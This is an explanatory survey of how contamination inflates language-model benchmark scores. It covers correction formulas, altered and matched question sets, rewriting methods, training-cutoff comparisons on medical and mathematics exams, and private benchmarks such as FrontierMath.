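Suppose the model answers an item correctly, but there is a 90% chance that it memorised the item and a 50% chance that it would have answered correctly without memorising it. The item then counts for 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55 instead of 1. An item that the model almost certainly never saw keeps its original score.

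Wei and colleagues tried this on MMLU in the simulated tests described earlier. They used a clean model and a contaminated one, each with 8 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. The table gives the typical error in points, measured against the clean model's score.

| Contaminated items | Error without correction | Error with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy each | 1.8 | 2.3 |
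| Random, 16 copies each | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies each | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| Easy items, 64 or 256 copies each | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard items, 64 or 256 copies each | 29.2 | 15.4 |

The correction works well when the items with many copies are a random selection. It removes only about half of the error when they are the hard items. When they are the easy ones, it makes the estimate much worse, because the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway, leaving almost nothing to correct. For items with a single copy, the correction slightly increases the error because the model's probabilities for them are almost the same as for clean items. This matters less because one copy adds little to the score.

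About ten spiked items are enough to calibrate the memorisation estimate, and Wikipedia passages can often replace test items. Estimating what the model would have answered anyway requires several hundred items. Only the developer can spike the training data, and Wei and colleagues tested the method only on exact copies. They do not correct for improvement on other items, because they regard it as part of what the model has learned. Under that rule, most of the 20-point gain on MuSR would stay in the score.

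## Altered and matched versions of public questions

Anyone can change the questions in a test, whereas only a developer can deliberately add them to a model's training data. If a model's score comes from memorising the questions, it should do worse on versions it has not seen.

Researchers make three such comparisons. The examples in the table use the earlier question about a man with a swollen toe and monosodium urate in his joint fluid.

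| Comparison | Example | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The same man and the same options in other words | The problem and its answer | The wording |
| Structural change | "None of the other answers" replaces "monosodium urate" | The case and the medical facts behind it | What the model has to do to get the answer right |
| Matched twin set | A new question about a woman whose swollen knee contains calcium pyrophosphate | Topic, format and difficulty, on average over many questions | Every detail, including the answer |

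Paraphrasing a question tests only whether a model has memorized the wording, since a model that has learned the answer can still recall it when the words change. Changing the question's structure can make a remembered answer less useful, but may also make the question harder. A twin set of matched questions avoids both problems if its questions are as hard as the originals.

### The missing correct answer

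*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether the new option was correct, which left 68 questions. This check matters because removing the best answer can leave another that is nearly as good. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question asking what to call an unborn animal that already has the basic structure of its kind. The answer is "a fetus", but without that option "an embryo" looks reasonable.

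Six models answered both versions of the 68 questions, with prompts that encouraged them to reason step by step.

| Model | Original, correct of 68 | Altered, correct of 68 | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 (92.6%) | 57 (83.8%) | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 (95.6%) | 54 (79.4%) | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4o | 60 (88.2%) | 42 (61.8%) | 26.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4o | 63 (92.6%) | 40 (58.8%) | 33.8 |
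| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4o | 58 (85.3%) | 33 (48.5%) | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 (80.9%) | 29 (42.6%) | 38.2 |

The article's text and its table match the middle three falls to different models, so it is unclear which is which. Bedi and colleagues report that even the smallest fall was statistically significant. (The limits of their confidence intervals are all multiples of 1/74 instead of 1/68, so they seem to come from a slightly larger set of questions.)

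Newer models have the same weakness. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) made a similar swap in questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU, and GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from about 90% to 64%. They also tried relabelling the options, moving the correct one, and asking for the wrong options instead of the right one. None of these other changes took GPT-5-mini below 80%.

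### From a fall in accuracy to memory

Bedi and colleagues argue that the swap leaves the clinical reasoning unchanged, so a model that truly reasons should keep its score. They take the falls as a sign of pattern matching, which is a broader charge than memorisation. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, had made the same swap in general-knowledge questions, and they concluded that the models with the largest falls were probably answering from memory. Written out, that argument runs as follows:

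1. The model scores lower on the altered questions than on the originals.
2. A model that had never seen the originals would score the same on both versions.
3. The fall therefore comes from having seen the originals.
4. Having seen them helps only because the model can recall their answers.
5. The original score therefore rested partly on memory.

Models score lower when the right answer to a question is replaced with "none of the above", but a model that had never seen the questions would probably score lower too, because the change makes them harder. Students also do worse, and they presumably hadn't memorised the answers. Tam and colleagues cite a study in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8%, a loss of about a third, when "none of the above" was the right answer. The 28 models that Tam and colleagues tested lost 30% to 50% of their accuracy on MMLU.

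In an ordinary question, a candidate can pick the option that seems best without being sure of it. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that language models work this way. To choose "none of the other answers", a candidate has to reject every other option. If a model correctly rejects each of three wrong options 90% of the time, and the three judgements are independent, it chooses the new option in only

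0.9³ = 0.729

of cases, or 73%. A model that scored 92% on the originals would then lose 19 points without having memorised anything.

Some models also avoid the new option, "none of the others". In the test by Sánchez Salido and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 66% to 9% on MMLU, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The researchers suggest that models learn from ordinary exams that this option is usually wrong, which is different from memorizing these particular questions.

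Further training can weaken this habit. Tam and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on altered versions of MMLU's separate training questions. Its score on altered test questions rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its score on the originals stayed at about 63%. The training closed most of the 35-point gap by changing how the model treated one option, "none of the above". Part of the gain came from choosing that option too readily, which also made the model do about nine points worse when the option was wrong.

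Memory may also still help a model after the swap. A model that recalls "monosodium urate" and doesn't find it among the options has a good reason to choose "none of the other answers". When Cocchieri and colleagues had GPT-5-mini answer without any options, it got about 86% right, compared with 64% after the swap. It apparently knew the answers to many of the questions it got wrong after the swap, but we can't tell whether it knew them from memory or from medical knowledge.

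For a more direct test, Sánchez Salido and colleagues made the same change to 950 Spanish university entrance questions that had never been public, so no model had seen them. On average, models lost 50% of their accuracy on these questions, compared with 57% on MMLU. If the change makes both sets harder by the same amount, only the difference between the two drops can come from memory. GPT-4o, tested in English, dropped 26 points on MMLU and 16 on the unpublished questions, a difference of 10 points. Even that difference may have another cause, because the two sets vary in subject and level.

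The researchers also say that accuracy fell more in a question's original language than in translation, which would suggest that the models remembered the published text. But in their averages, accuracy fell slightly less in the original language for both sets. On MMLU, it fell by 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish.

The falls in accuracy still matter, because a doctor might ask a model to choose between three diagnoses that are all wrong, and a model that picks one anyway could do harm. But this is a weakness in handling the options, and we can't tell from its size how much contamination inflated the original score.

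### Polish examinations with little sign of contamination

In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) made four structural changes to exam questions and also looked for contamination. They added more than 15,000 questions to an existing collection of Polish professional examinations, mostly from specialist examinations for pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians, bringing the total to 38,431. The changes apply to 68% of these. The table gives the scores of Qwen3.5-122B, the best of the 21 models they tested, on the English version of the final examination for doctors. Each row compares the same questions before and after the change.

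| Original question | Altered question | Original score (%) | Altered score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The options combine numbered statements, such as "1 and 2" | The model lists every true statement | 83.5 | 63.0 |
| Some options refer to others, such as "A and B are correct" | The model selects every correct option | 82.1 | 51.2 |
| Ordinary options | "None of the answers is correct" replaces the right option | 89.0 | 57.0 |
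| Ordinary options | The model answers in its own words, and another model grades it | – | – |

Qwen3.5-122B's score fell by an average of 28.4 points on the English examinations and 31 points on the Polish ones, excluding the free-text questions. It answered 63% of the free-text questions correctly, averaged over all the examinations. The researchers did not test any of the leading commercial models.

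In one test for contamination, six models had to pick out the original wording of a question from several altered versions. Estimates of contamination ranged from 3% to 27%, but they weren't consistently lower for the 2026 examinations, which the models could not have trained on, than for those of 2015 and 2020. Most of the estimated contamination was therefore probably error. The models also did no worse on recent examinations in English than on older ones.

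Lasik and colleagues searched the web for questions from a 2023 examination taken by new doctors and found 36 of 194 on pages that also gave the correct answer. They found none from the specialist board examination of the same season. If memorization had caused the drops in accuracy, the new doctors' examination should have shown the larger drop. Yet across all the years tested in Polish, Qwen3.5-122B fell by 30.8 points on the new doctors' examination and 31.5 on the specialists'. Tests like these can miss contamination, but they don't support memorization as the main cause.

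Greater difficulty is a simpler explanation for the falls in accuracy. One question lists three statements about chemotherapy, with the options "1 and 2", "all of the above", "1 and 3", "2 only" and "3 only". A candidate who knows that statement 1 is true and statement 3 is false can choose "1 and 2" without knowing whether statement 2 is true. Without the options, the candidate also has to judge statement 2.

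One small medical model, MediPhi, even improved when "none of the answers is correct" replaced the right option, going from 33% to 61% on the Polish examination for new doctors. Lasik and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards that option. They conclude that ordinary multiple-choice scores don't reliably reflect medical competence. The results show that scores depend heavily on the format, but no doctors took the altered examinations, so we don't know how much their scores would have fallen.

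### A matched twin for GSM8K

A twin set keeps the task the same. GSM1k, now mainly of historical interest, is a twin of GSM8K, the public set of school mathematics problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was made. People wrote the new problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote another that took that many. A second person solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers dropped it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed this check and a further review. The researchers kept 1,205, chosen so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

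People also took two tests of how closely GSM1k matches GSM8K. When asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five, they were right 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. That second sample was small, but neither result suggests that GSM1k is harder.

The worst models scored about 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size. That pattern is more convincing than one model's result, because a score near 70% on 1,205 problems has a margin of error of 2.6 points either way. The strongest models of the time, including OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's, did about equally well on both sets. Models with large gaps could still solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower on GSM1k but got more than half of it right.

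If the two sets are well matched, the accuracy gap between them measures the inflation but doesn't identify its cause. Zhang and colleagues found that models with larger gaps tended to assign GSM8K's text a higher probability, as expected if they had memorised it, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had trained on a few GSM8K problems and showed almost no gap. The researchers suggest that some developers had collected training problems similar to GSM8K, or had chosen the version of their model that scored best on it.

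Later work shows that a twin set can also miss some effects of training on a test. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on half of the MuSR puzzles, and its score rose on the other half too, so a twin set would have shown hardly any gap. A twin set also stays unseen only until it is published, and Zhang and colleagues committed to publishing GSM1k by June 2025.

### Rewriting as a remedy

Writing new questions is expensive. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a cost of more than $120,000 for the 448 questions in GPQA, or about $270 each. Rewriting existing questions by machine is much cheaper, and the paper tests 20 ways of doing it on ten models and five benchmarks.

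Researchers started with models that had passed three contamination tests, then contaminated them by fine-tuning them on the benchmarks. In the mild version, each model trained on the test questions once, mixed with 20,000 other examples. In the intensive version, it trained on only the test questions, three times. This gave the researchers a score from before the contamination, which most studies of altered questions lack.

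A rewriting method that brings a contaminated model's accuracy back to the clean score hasn't necessarily worked. A clean model might solve the first two of five original questions, and a contaminated one the last two of the rewritten versions. Both score 40%, but on different questions. Sun and colleagues therefore compared results question by question. For question i, let xᵢ be the clean model's result on the original, yᵢ its result on the rewritten version, and zᵢ the contaminated model's result on the rewritten version, each 1 or 0. Then

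fidelity = share of questions with xᵢ = yᵢ

resistance = share of questions with yᵢ = zᵢ

High fidelity means the rewritten question still tests much the same thing, and high resistance means training on the original made little difference to the result. The table gives some of the averages for MMLU.

| Rewriting method | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
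| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.865 |
| Options in a new order | 0.814 | 0.891 | 0.868 |
| Six changes combined | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New recall question based on the old one | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |

Replacing words with synonyms removed almost none of the effect of contamination. None of the 16 methods meant to preserve a question's meaning had significantly higher resistance to contamination than the unchanged questions on all five benchmarks. Methods that generated a new question from the old one came closest to restoring the clean model's results, but they had low fidelity.

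Translation into Chinese scored about 0.96 on both measures for one benchmark, RepliQA. RepliQA's questions are about invented entities, so a clean model probably fails most of them in any language, which makes high fidelity easy to achieve.

Some rewrites changed a question's meaning. The combined method turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong. Another method turned a question about the products of a simple chemical reaction into a much harder comparison with other reactions.

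Fidelity can be low even when a question's meaning hasn't changed. Reordering the options normally preserves the meaning, yet it changed the clean models' results on almost a fifth of the questions. High resistance can also mislead, because earlier training can't make a difference on a new question so easy that every model gets it right. The model that writes a new question also supplies its answer, and Sun and colleagues found that some of these answers were wrong. Someone then has to check the questions by hand, which takes away much of the saving.

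## Dating questions against the training cutoff

Using recent questions seems to be an easier safeguard than rewriting questions or writing matched ones, because a model can't have trained on a question first published after its training data ended. Researchers also use dates to look for contamination, by comparing a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Many take a *post-cutoff drop*, lower accuracy on the later questions, as a sign that the model had memorized some of the earlier ones.

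### Four dates

Both uses involve four dates: when somebody wrote the question, when it first became public, the model's stated cutoff, and when the researchers ran the test. The table lists these dates for two studies discussed below.

| Date | American sample questions, tested on ChatGPT | German autumn 2024 examination, tested on GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody wrote the questions | Unknown, possibly years before release | Before October 2024 |
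| The questions became public | June 2022 at the latest | Candidates saw them in October 2024; paid services reproduce them |
| Stated cutoff | 1 January 2022 | June 2024 |
| Researchers ran the test | December 2022 | February or March 2026 |

The date of first publication matters most and is often the hardest to establish. An official USMLE question can be in use for years before its owners release it, and candidates may post it from memory in the meantime. Researchers usually know only the date of their own copy, which may be a later edition. The web address of USMLE's *Sample Test Questions Step 1* (2026) contains the date October 2021, but the booklet gives April 2026 as its latest update. Neither date shows when a particular question first appeared.

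The date a model was tested matters because its developer may have updated it since its release, or given it a web search tool that can find the questions.

### What a stated cutoff leaves out

Many developers state no cutoff. Cirkel and colleagues, who ran the German study, checked the official documentation of 13 models and could not verify a cutoff for seven of them, including models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba.

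The cutoff dates they did find are approximate and apply to pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Fine-tuning comes later and can use newer text. The version of GPT-5.4 in the German study is from 5 March 2026 and has a cutoff of August 2025, so OpenAI had about half a year to add newer material. The amount may be small, as with the late data in Claude Opus 5, but fine-tuning sets often include examination questions.

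A vendor can also change a model without changing its name. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on questions about hearing disorders. They identified eight by a dated version, but accessed the other two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, through general names that their vendors can attach to newer versions. With chat services, it is even harder to know which version was tested, since users often can't choose one. An update is one possible reason ChatGPT's scores on the AMBOSS question bank rose by 12 to 16 points between two studies.

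Training data covers the months just before a cutoff more thinly than earlier years, because the collections in a training set end on different dates and people keep copying and discussing a question long after it appears. If copies of an exam question reach the web at a steady rate over two years, a training set that ends two months after the exam contains a twelfth of them, and one that ends a year after the exam contains half. A model is therefore less likely to have memorised questions from shortly before its cutoff than older ones, which weakens any comparison of questions from just before and just after the cutoff.

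### The June 2022 sample questions

The best-known argument from dates is now mainly of historical interest. In *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on official sample questions about three weeks after its release. They took 376 questions from the June 2022 release on the USMLE website and removed those with images. They report that 350 remained, although their counts for the three Steps add up to 343. Excluding answers that the graders classed as indeterminate, ChatGPT scored 55.8% on Step 1, 59.1% on Step 2 and 61.3% on Step 3 in the ordinary multiple-choice format, against a pass mark of about 60%.

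Kung and colleagues gave 1 January 2022 as the end of ChatGPT's training data and concluded that it was "guaranteed" not to have seen any of the questions. That conclusion requires all of the following:

- The questions first appeared in the June 2022 release.
- Nobody had published equivalent text earlier, such as a candidate's reconstruction.
- No later data entered the model through fine-tuning or an update.
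- The model could not look up the questions during the test.

The last condition held, because ChatGPT had no access to the web at the time. The third is uncertain, because Kung and colleagues mention that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT further with supervised and reinforcement learning but give no dates for the data used.

The first condition is the most doubtful, because the examiners had published sample booklets before. USMLE's *Step 3 Sample Test Questions* (2020) was updated in November 2020, its *Step 1 Sample Test Questions* (2021) in February 2021, and its *Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (CK) Sample Test Questions* (2021) in March 2021. The Step 1 booklet in the June 2022 release, *Sample Test Questions for US Medical Licensing Examination Step 1* (2022), is also an update. Any question that the examiners carried over from the earlier booklets had been public for at least nine months before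 the cutoff.

The examiners reuse sample questions. The February 2021 booklet has 119, and its introduction tells candidates that most are the same as those in the practice software on the website. That doesn't show how many were kept in the 2022 edition. Kung and colleagues don't report comparing the editions, which would have been a more direct check than relying on the release date.

They did search Google for a random selection of the questions, and found no answers, explanations or related content indexed before 2022. They don't give the number of questions they checked, which determines how much the result is worth. If a share r of the questions is old and a search always finds the old ones, the chance that k random checks miss them all is

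(1 − r)ᵏ

If 20% of the questions predate the training cutoff (r = 0.2), there is an 11% chance that ten checks will find no match. It takes about 30 checks without a match to make a share of 10% or more unlikely. A real search also misses some copies from before the cutoff, such as those behind a login.

Reuse could have affected the main claim that ChatGPT performed at or near the pass mark. If ChatGPT recalled a tenth of the Step 3 questions and got 95% of those right, it would have got 57.6% of the rest right, compared with its overall score of 61.3%. Counting indeterminate answers as wrong makes a larger difference, lowering the Step 3 score to 55.7% and the Step 1 score from 55.8% to 36.1%.

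Shaikh, Jeelani-Shaikh and colleagues made the same argument two years later in *Collaborative intelligence in AI* (2025). They removed questions with images or tables from the June 2022 set, which left 325. Five copies of GPT-4 then answered these questions and discussed any disagreement until they reached a consensus. The consensus was correct on 97% of the Step 1 questions, 93% of Step 2 and 94% of Step 3.

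Shaikh and colleagues wrote that GPT-4's September 2021 cutoff ensured that the questions were not in its training data. All three earlier booklets predate that cutoff, and the researchers report no comparison with them. They also list the model in their settings only as "gpt-4", without a dated version.

Recall probably made little difference to their main finding, that the group did better than a single GPT-4, because both used the same model and the same questions. But they also published transcripts of the discussions of each question. The set has now been public for more than four years, so its release date is no evidence that a current model wasn't trained on it.

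### Three causes of a post-cutoff drop

When accuracy does fall after the cutoff, lost memorisation is only one possible reason. The model may also lack the knowledge that later questions require, such as a guideline that changed last year. Or the later questions may just be harder. If E is a model's accuracy on the earlier questions and L its accuracy on the later ones, the drop is

E − L = I + K + H

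where I is the inflation from memorised earlier questions, K the accuracy lost to outdated knowledge, and H the difference in difficulty. H is negative if the later questions are easier, and it can then hide the other two.

Outdated answer keys can also hide a drop. Kung and colleagues point out that some of the medicine in MedQA is already out of date. A model with current knowledge would lose marks on such questions, which lowers E.

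Researchers can separate the three causes by changing the model, the questions or the material available to the model.

| Cause | A model whose cutoff comes after both sets | The same questions in new words | The same model with current reference material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost memorisation | No drop, if it had equal exposure to both sets | The drop shrinks, if the memory depends on the wording | The drop mostly remains |
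| Outdated knowledge | No drop | The drop remains | The drop shrinks |
| Harder recent questions | The drop remains | The drop remains | The drop mostly remains |

A model with a later training cutoff is the most useful control, because its drop in accuracy on the newer questions mainly reflects how much harder they are. Suppose the tested model loses 5 points and the control loses 3. If the added difficulty affects both equally, memorisation and outdated knowledge together account for the other 2 points. All three causes could contribute to the falls of up to four points on LiveMedBench's newer cases.

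### The German licensing examinations

Cirkel and colleagues had unusually good material for such a comparison. Their 7,485 questions came directly from Germany's examining body and covered 24 licensing examinations from 2019 to 2024. Half of the examinations are the M1, which students take after their second year and is mostly basic science. The other half are the M2, which they take after their fifth year and is mostly clinical.

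Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 99.31% of the M1 questions and 98.37% of the M2 questions correctly. On questions without images, students averaged 71.2% on the M1 and 74.7% on the M2. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, a model small enough to run locally, scored 94.2% on the M1 and 89.6% on the M2.

The questions aren't on the open web in the form the researchers used, but students may have copied some from the paid preparation services into notes they share online. High scores therefore can't show that the models were answering unseen questions, and the researchers used the examination dates to look for signs that the models had memorized questions.

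Three of the models have cutoffs between the spring examinations of March and April 2024 and the autumn examinations of October 2024. If memory had helped them with the spring questions, their scores should have fallen in the autumn. The table shows the changes on questions without images, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper gives them. The last three models are controls, since their cutoffs come after both sets of examinations.

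| Model | Stated cutoff | Change on the M1 (points) | Change on the M2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | June 2024 | −0.22 (−4.32 to +3.79) | −1.03 (−6.14 to +4.04) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | June 2024 | −0.14 (−3.57 to +3.21) | −3.35 (−7.24 to +0.14) |
| Gemma 3 | August 2024 | −0.86 (−7.84 to +6.08) | −2.80 (−9.66 to +4.01) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | Near zero | −2.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2025 | Near zero | −2.62 |
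| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | Near zero | −3.76 |

The autumn M2 was probably just harder, since the first three models lost 2.4 points on average and the controls lost 2.9. A harder examination also tends to lower a weaker model's score more than a nearly perfect model's, so difficulty alone could easily account for the falls of the first three. Without the controls, those falls might look like contamination.

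The control models aren't perfect, because copies of the spring questions had more time than the autumn ones to spread before the models' training cutoffs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's training data ended only about three months after the autumn examination. Some of its drop in accuracy could in principle come from better recall of the spring questions, and subtracting that drop from the other models' drops would then hide a similar effect in them.

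The wide intervals are a bigger limitation. Cirkel and colleagues write that all six comfortably include zero, but one barely does, ending at +0.14. More importantly, the intervals are also compatible with substantial score inflation. Suppose GPT-OSS 20B would score 94% on unseen M1 questions but perfectly recalled half of the spring examination. It would score 97% in the spring and 94% in the autumn, and a fall of 3 points is well inside its interval.

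The intervals are wide because each examination has only about 270 questions without images. For a model that scores 94%, the difference between two such examinations has a margin of error of about 4 points. Reducing that to 1 point would take more than 4,000 questions from each side of the cutoff, which is more than the whole M1 series contains. In earlier estimates for twelve models on public medical questions, recall added between 0.9 and 1.8 points, an effect this test would almost certainly miss.

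The spring examination also took place only two or three months before the cutoff of the GPT-OSS models, so its questions had little time to reach the open web and enter a training set. The comparison therefore provides little information about the questions from 2019 to 2023, which had years to spread.

For those, the researchers checked whether models did better on older examinations. They numbered the examinations from oldest to newest, so a negative correlation between number and accuracy would fit gradual leakage. The correlations ranged from −0.586 for GPT-5.4 to +0.357 for GPT-OSS 20B on the M1, and from −0.336 to +0.322 on the M2. With only 12 examinations, a correlation of about 0.59 or more in either direction would arise by chance around one time in twenty. One value near that size among 13 models is unremarkable, and GPT-5.4's M1 scores all lie between 98.9% and 100%.

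Cirkel and colleagues reasonably conclude that the results are consistent with little direct contamination, without ruling out exposure to paraphrased questions. The autumn scores of the first three models are also useful without any comparison, because candidates hadn't yet seen those questions at the cutoff. Unless later fine-tuning included the questions, recall of them didn't inflate the scores.

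### Stable scores across examination years

Other researchers have treated steady scores over time as stronger evidence than they are. *PersianMedQA* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) uses 20,785 questions from Iranian medical examinations between 2011 and 2024. Accuracy was about the same on the questions from 2023 and 2024, which the researchers say are later than most of the models' cutoffs, as on earlier ones. They took this as a strong sign that the questions hadn't been in the training data.

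Accuracy dipped on the questions from 2020 and 2021, which Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues attribute to harder examinations during the pandemic. This is plausible, since students had more time to study and examiners reportedly raised the level. But if harder questions can lower scores, easier questions in 2023 and 2024 could have hidden a drop in accuracy from the loss of memorised answers. Candidates' results for each year would help show how difficulty changed. The Polish researchers also found no decline on recent examinations in English, but they had a second contamination test to compare with that result.

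Not every model has a training cutoff earlier than the examinations, either. A separate study lists January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the strongest models on the Persian questions, and none of the examination years comes after that date.

How results are plotted can also smooth out a sudden drop. In *InteractBench*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested models on 322 programming problems in which a program has to request information as it runs. For each year, they calculated a model's average score on all problems from that year or later. The curves for six models changed gradually, and they saw no "cliff" that would point to memorisation.

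A sudden drop in accuracy would often look gradual in such a curve, because each point averages all the problems from a starting year onwards. Suppose a set has equal numbers of problems from each year between 2020 and 2025, and a model solves 50% of those up to 2023 and 40% of the later ones. Its average is 46.7% for 2020 onwards, then 46%, 45%, 43.3%, 40% and 40% as the starting year moves forward. The largest step is 3.3 points, although accuracy fell by 10 points between 2023 and 2024. Separate scores for each year would show the full drop, but with only 322 problems they would be noisy.

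### The same papers, two kinds of question

Whether accuracy drops after the training cutoff can also depend on how researchers turn a dated text into questions. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025. Its first set contained 1,643 questions that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote from theorems in the papers. Each had one definite answer and needed several steps of reasoning. People checked the questions and rejected 2.8%.

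The eight models that answered this set scored an average of 2.19 points higher on papers from after their cutoffs (95% interval 0.61 to 3.78). The interval is probably too narrow, because the researchers treated the eight models' results in two subjects as 16 independent observations. All the models answered the same questions, so an easy batch would have raised all their scores.

For the second set, the researchers took 400 of the papers, removed five important terms from each abstract, and had the models fill in the blanks. One abstract, for example, describes a method for bounding the behaviour of "[blank] processes", where the missing word is presumably "stochastic". The machine-written question from the same paper requires calculating an explicit bound on a sequence.

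| Model | Stated cutoff | Change after the cutoff, machine-written physics questions (points) | Change after the cutoff, fill-in-the-blank questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | June 2024 | +3.7 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | August 2024 | +5.1 | −2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | +2.5 | −1.5 |

The changes in accuracy have different signs for all three models, but the drops on the fill-in-the-blank questions are small. If half of the 2,000 blanks came from each side of the cutoff, the margin of error would be about 4 points either way. Three other models dropped 3.5 to 5.3 points on blanks from an earlier collection of mathematics papers, which makes the pattern more convincing.

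Another experiment used LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems. Earlier researchers had found a clear drop in accuracy on problems published after a model's training cutoff. Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini rewrite the statements of 400 problems from May 2023 to March 2024 so that the same solutions still worked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which had shown the drop on the original problems, showed no clear drop on the rewritten ones.

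The researchers see this as a reason to distrust the drop as a signal of contamination, but it also supports memorisation as the cause of the original drop. The rewriting kept each problem's date and solution, so if the later problems had simply been harder, their rewritten versions should have been harder too. Memorisation explains the result only if the rewriting mainly lowered scores on the earlier problems, rather than raising them on the later ones, perhaps by making unclear statements clearer.

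The result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that synonyms and back-translation remove almost none of the effect of contamination. But in the earlier experiment, the researchers had fine-tuned models directly on the test questions shortly before testing them, and memories from ordinary pre-training may depend more on the exact wording. Rewriting with o4-mini may also have changed the statements more thoroughly than synonyms or back-translation would.

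Rewriting the questions didn't always remove the drop in accuracy after a model's cutoff. On multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell 7.59 points with the original wording and 4.99 with the new one. GPT-4's accuracy fell 1.04 points with the original wording and rose 2.81 with the new one. A model can't learn about events after its cutoff from its training data, so a fall of only about one point suggests that this test barely depended on knowing the events. GPT-4 may have worked out many answers from the options.

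Zhang and colleagues chose 40 papers that were certainly in the training data of OLMo 2 7B, an open model. They used *influence functions*, which estimate how the probability of an answer would change if one training document had been given slightly more weight. Among 10,000 sampled documents, the source paper ranked first in influence for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions and 17.5% of the machine-written ones. The higher figure is unsurprising because the fill-in-the-blank questions repeat most of an abstract word for word.

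A model can therefore have trained on the source of a question without this showing in its answer, and Zhang and colleagues stress that contamination is possible even when accuracy doesn't drop after the cutoff. Training on a paper doesn't inflate the score if it gives the model no advantage on the question. But the rise in accuracy after the cutoff remains unexplained. The researchers suggest that recent papers may contain more trivial results, and the resulting easier questions could have hidden a real drop.

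The audiology benchmark would be a poor candidate for a date test for similar reasons. Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 3,175 questions from research articles published between 2015 and 2025, and tested four models on them in August 2025. Zhang and colleagues list training cutoffs of June 2024 and January 2025 for OpenAI and Google models of the same generation, so although the questions were new, at most the last year or so of articles could have come out after the cutoffs. Even with many newer articles, accuracy might not drop after the cutoff, since a language model wrote these questions too.

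## Secret, restricted and regularly replaced questions

A question that appeared after a model's training cutoff stays unseen only until developers train newer models on it. Test owners can delay this by keeping the question secret, leaving it with an examining body that decides who may use it, or replacing it on a schedule.

| Method | How it keeps questions unseen | Cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
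| Secrecy | The owner publishes scores but not questions | Outsiders can't look for errors in the answer key | Somebody with access passes the questions on, or a test puts them on a developer's servers |
| Restricted access | An examining body or hospital lets approved researchers use its questions | Other researchers can't repeat the test | Candidates post questions from memory, or researchers send them to a commercial model |
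| Regular replacement | New questions replace the old ones before developers can train on them | Somebody has to write and check each new set, and scores from different sets aren't directly comparable | Training data catches up with the newest set, or the model finds the answers online |

### Who owns FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, made FrontierMath, the mostly private mathematics benchmark. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. OpenAI paid for the work, but many of the mathematicians didn't know that. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but 50, for which it was to receive only the problem statements. Epoch may test any model on the problems but needs OpenAI's written permission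 to share them with anyone else.

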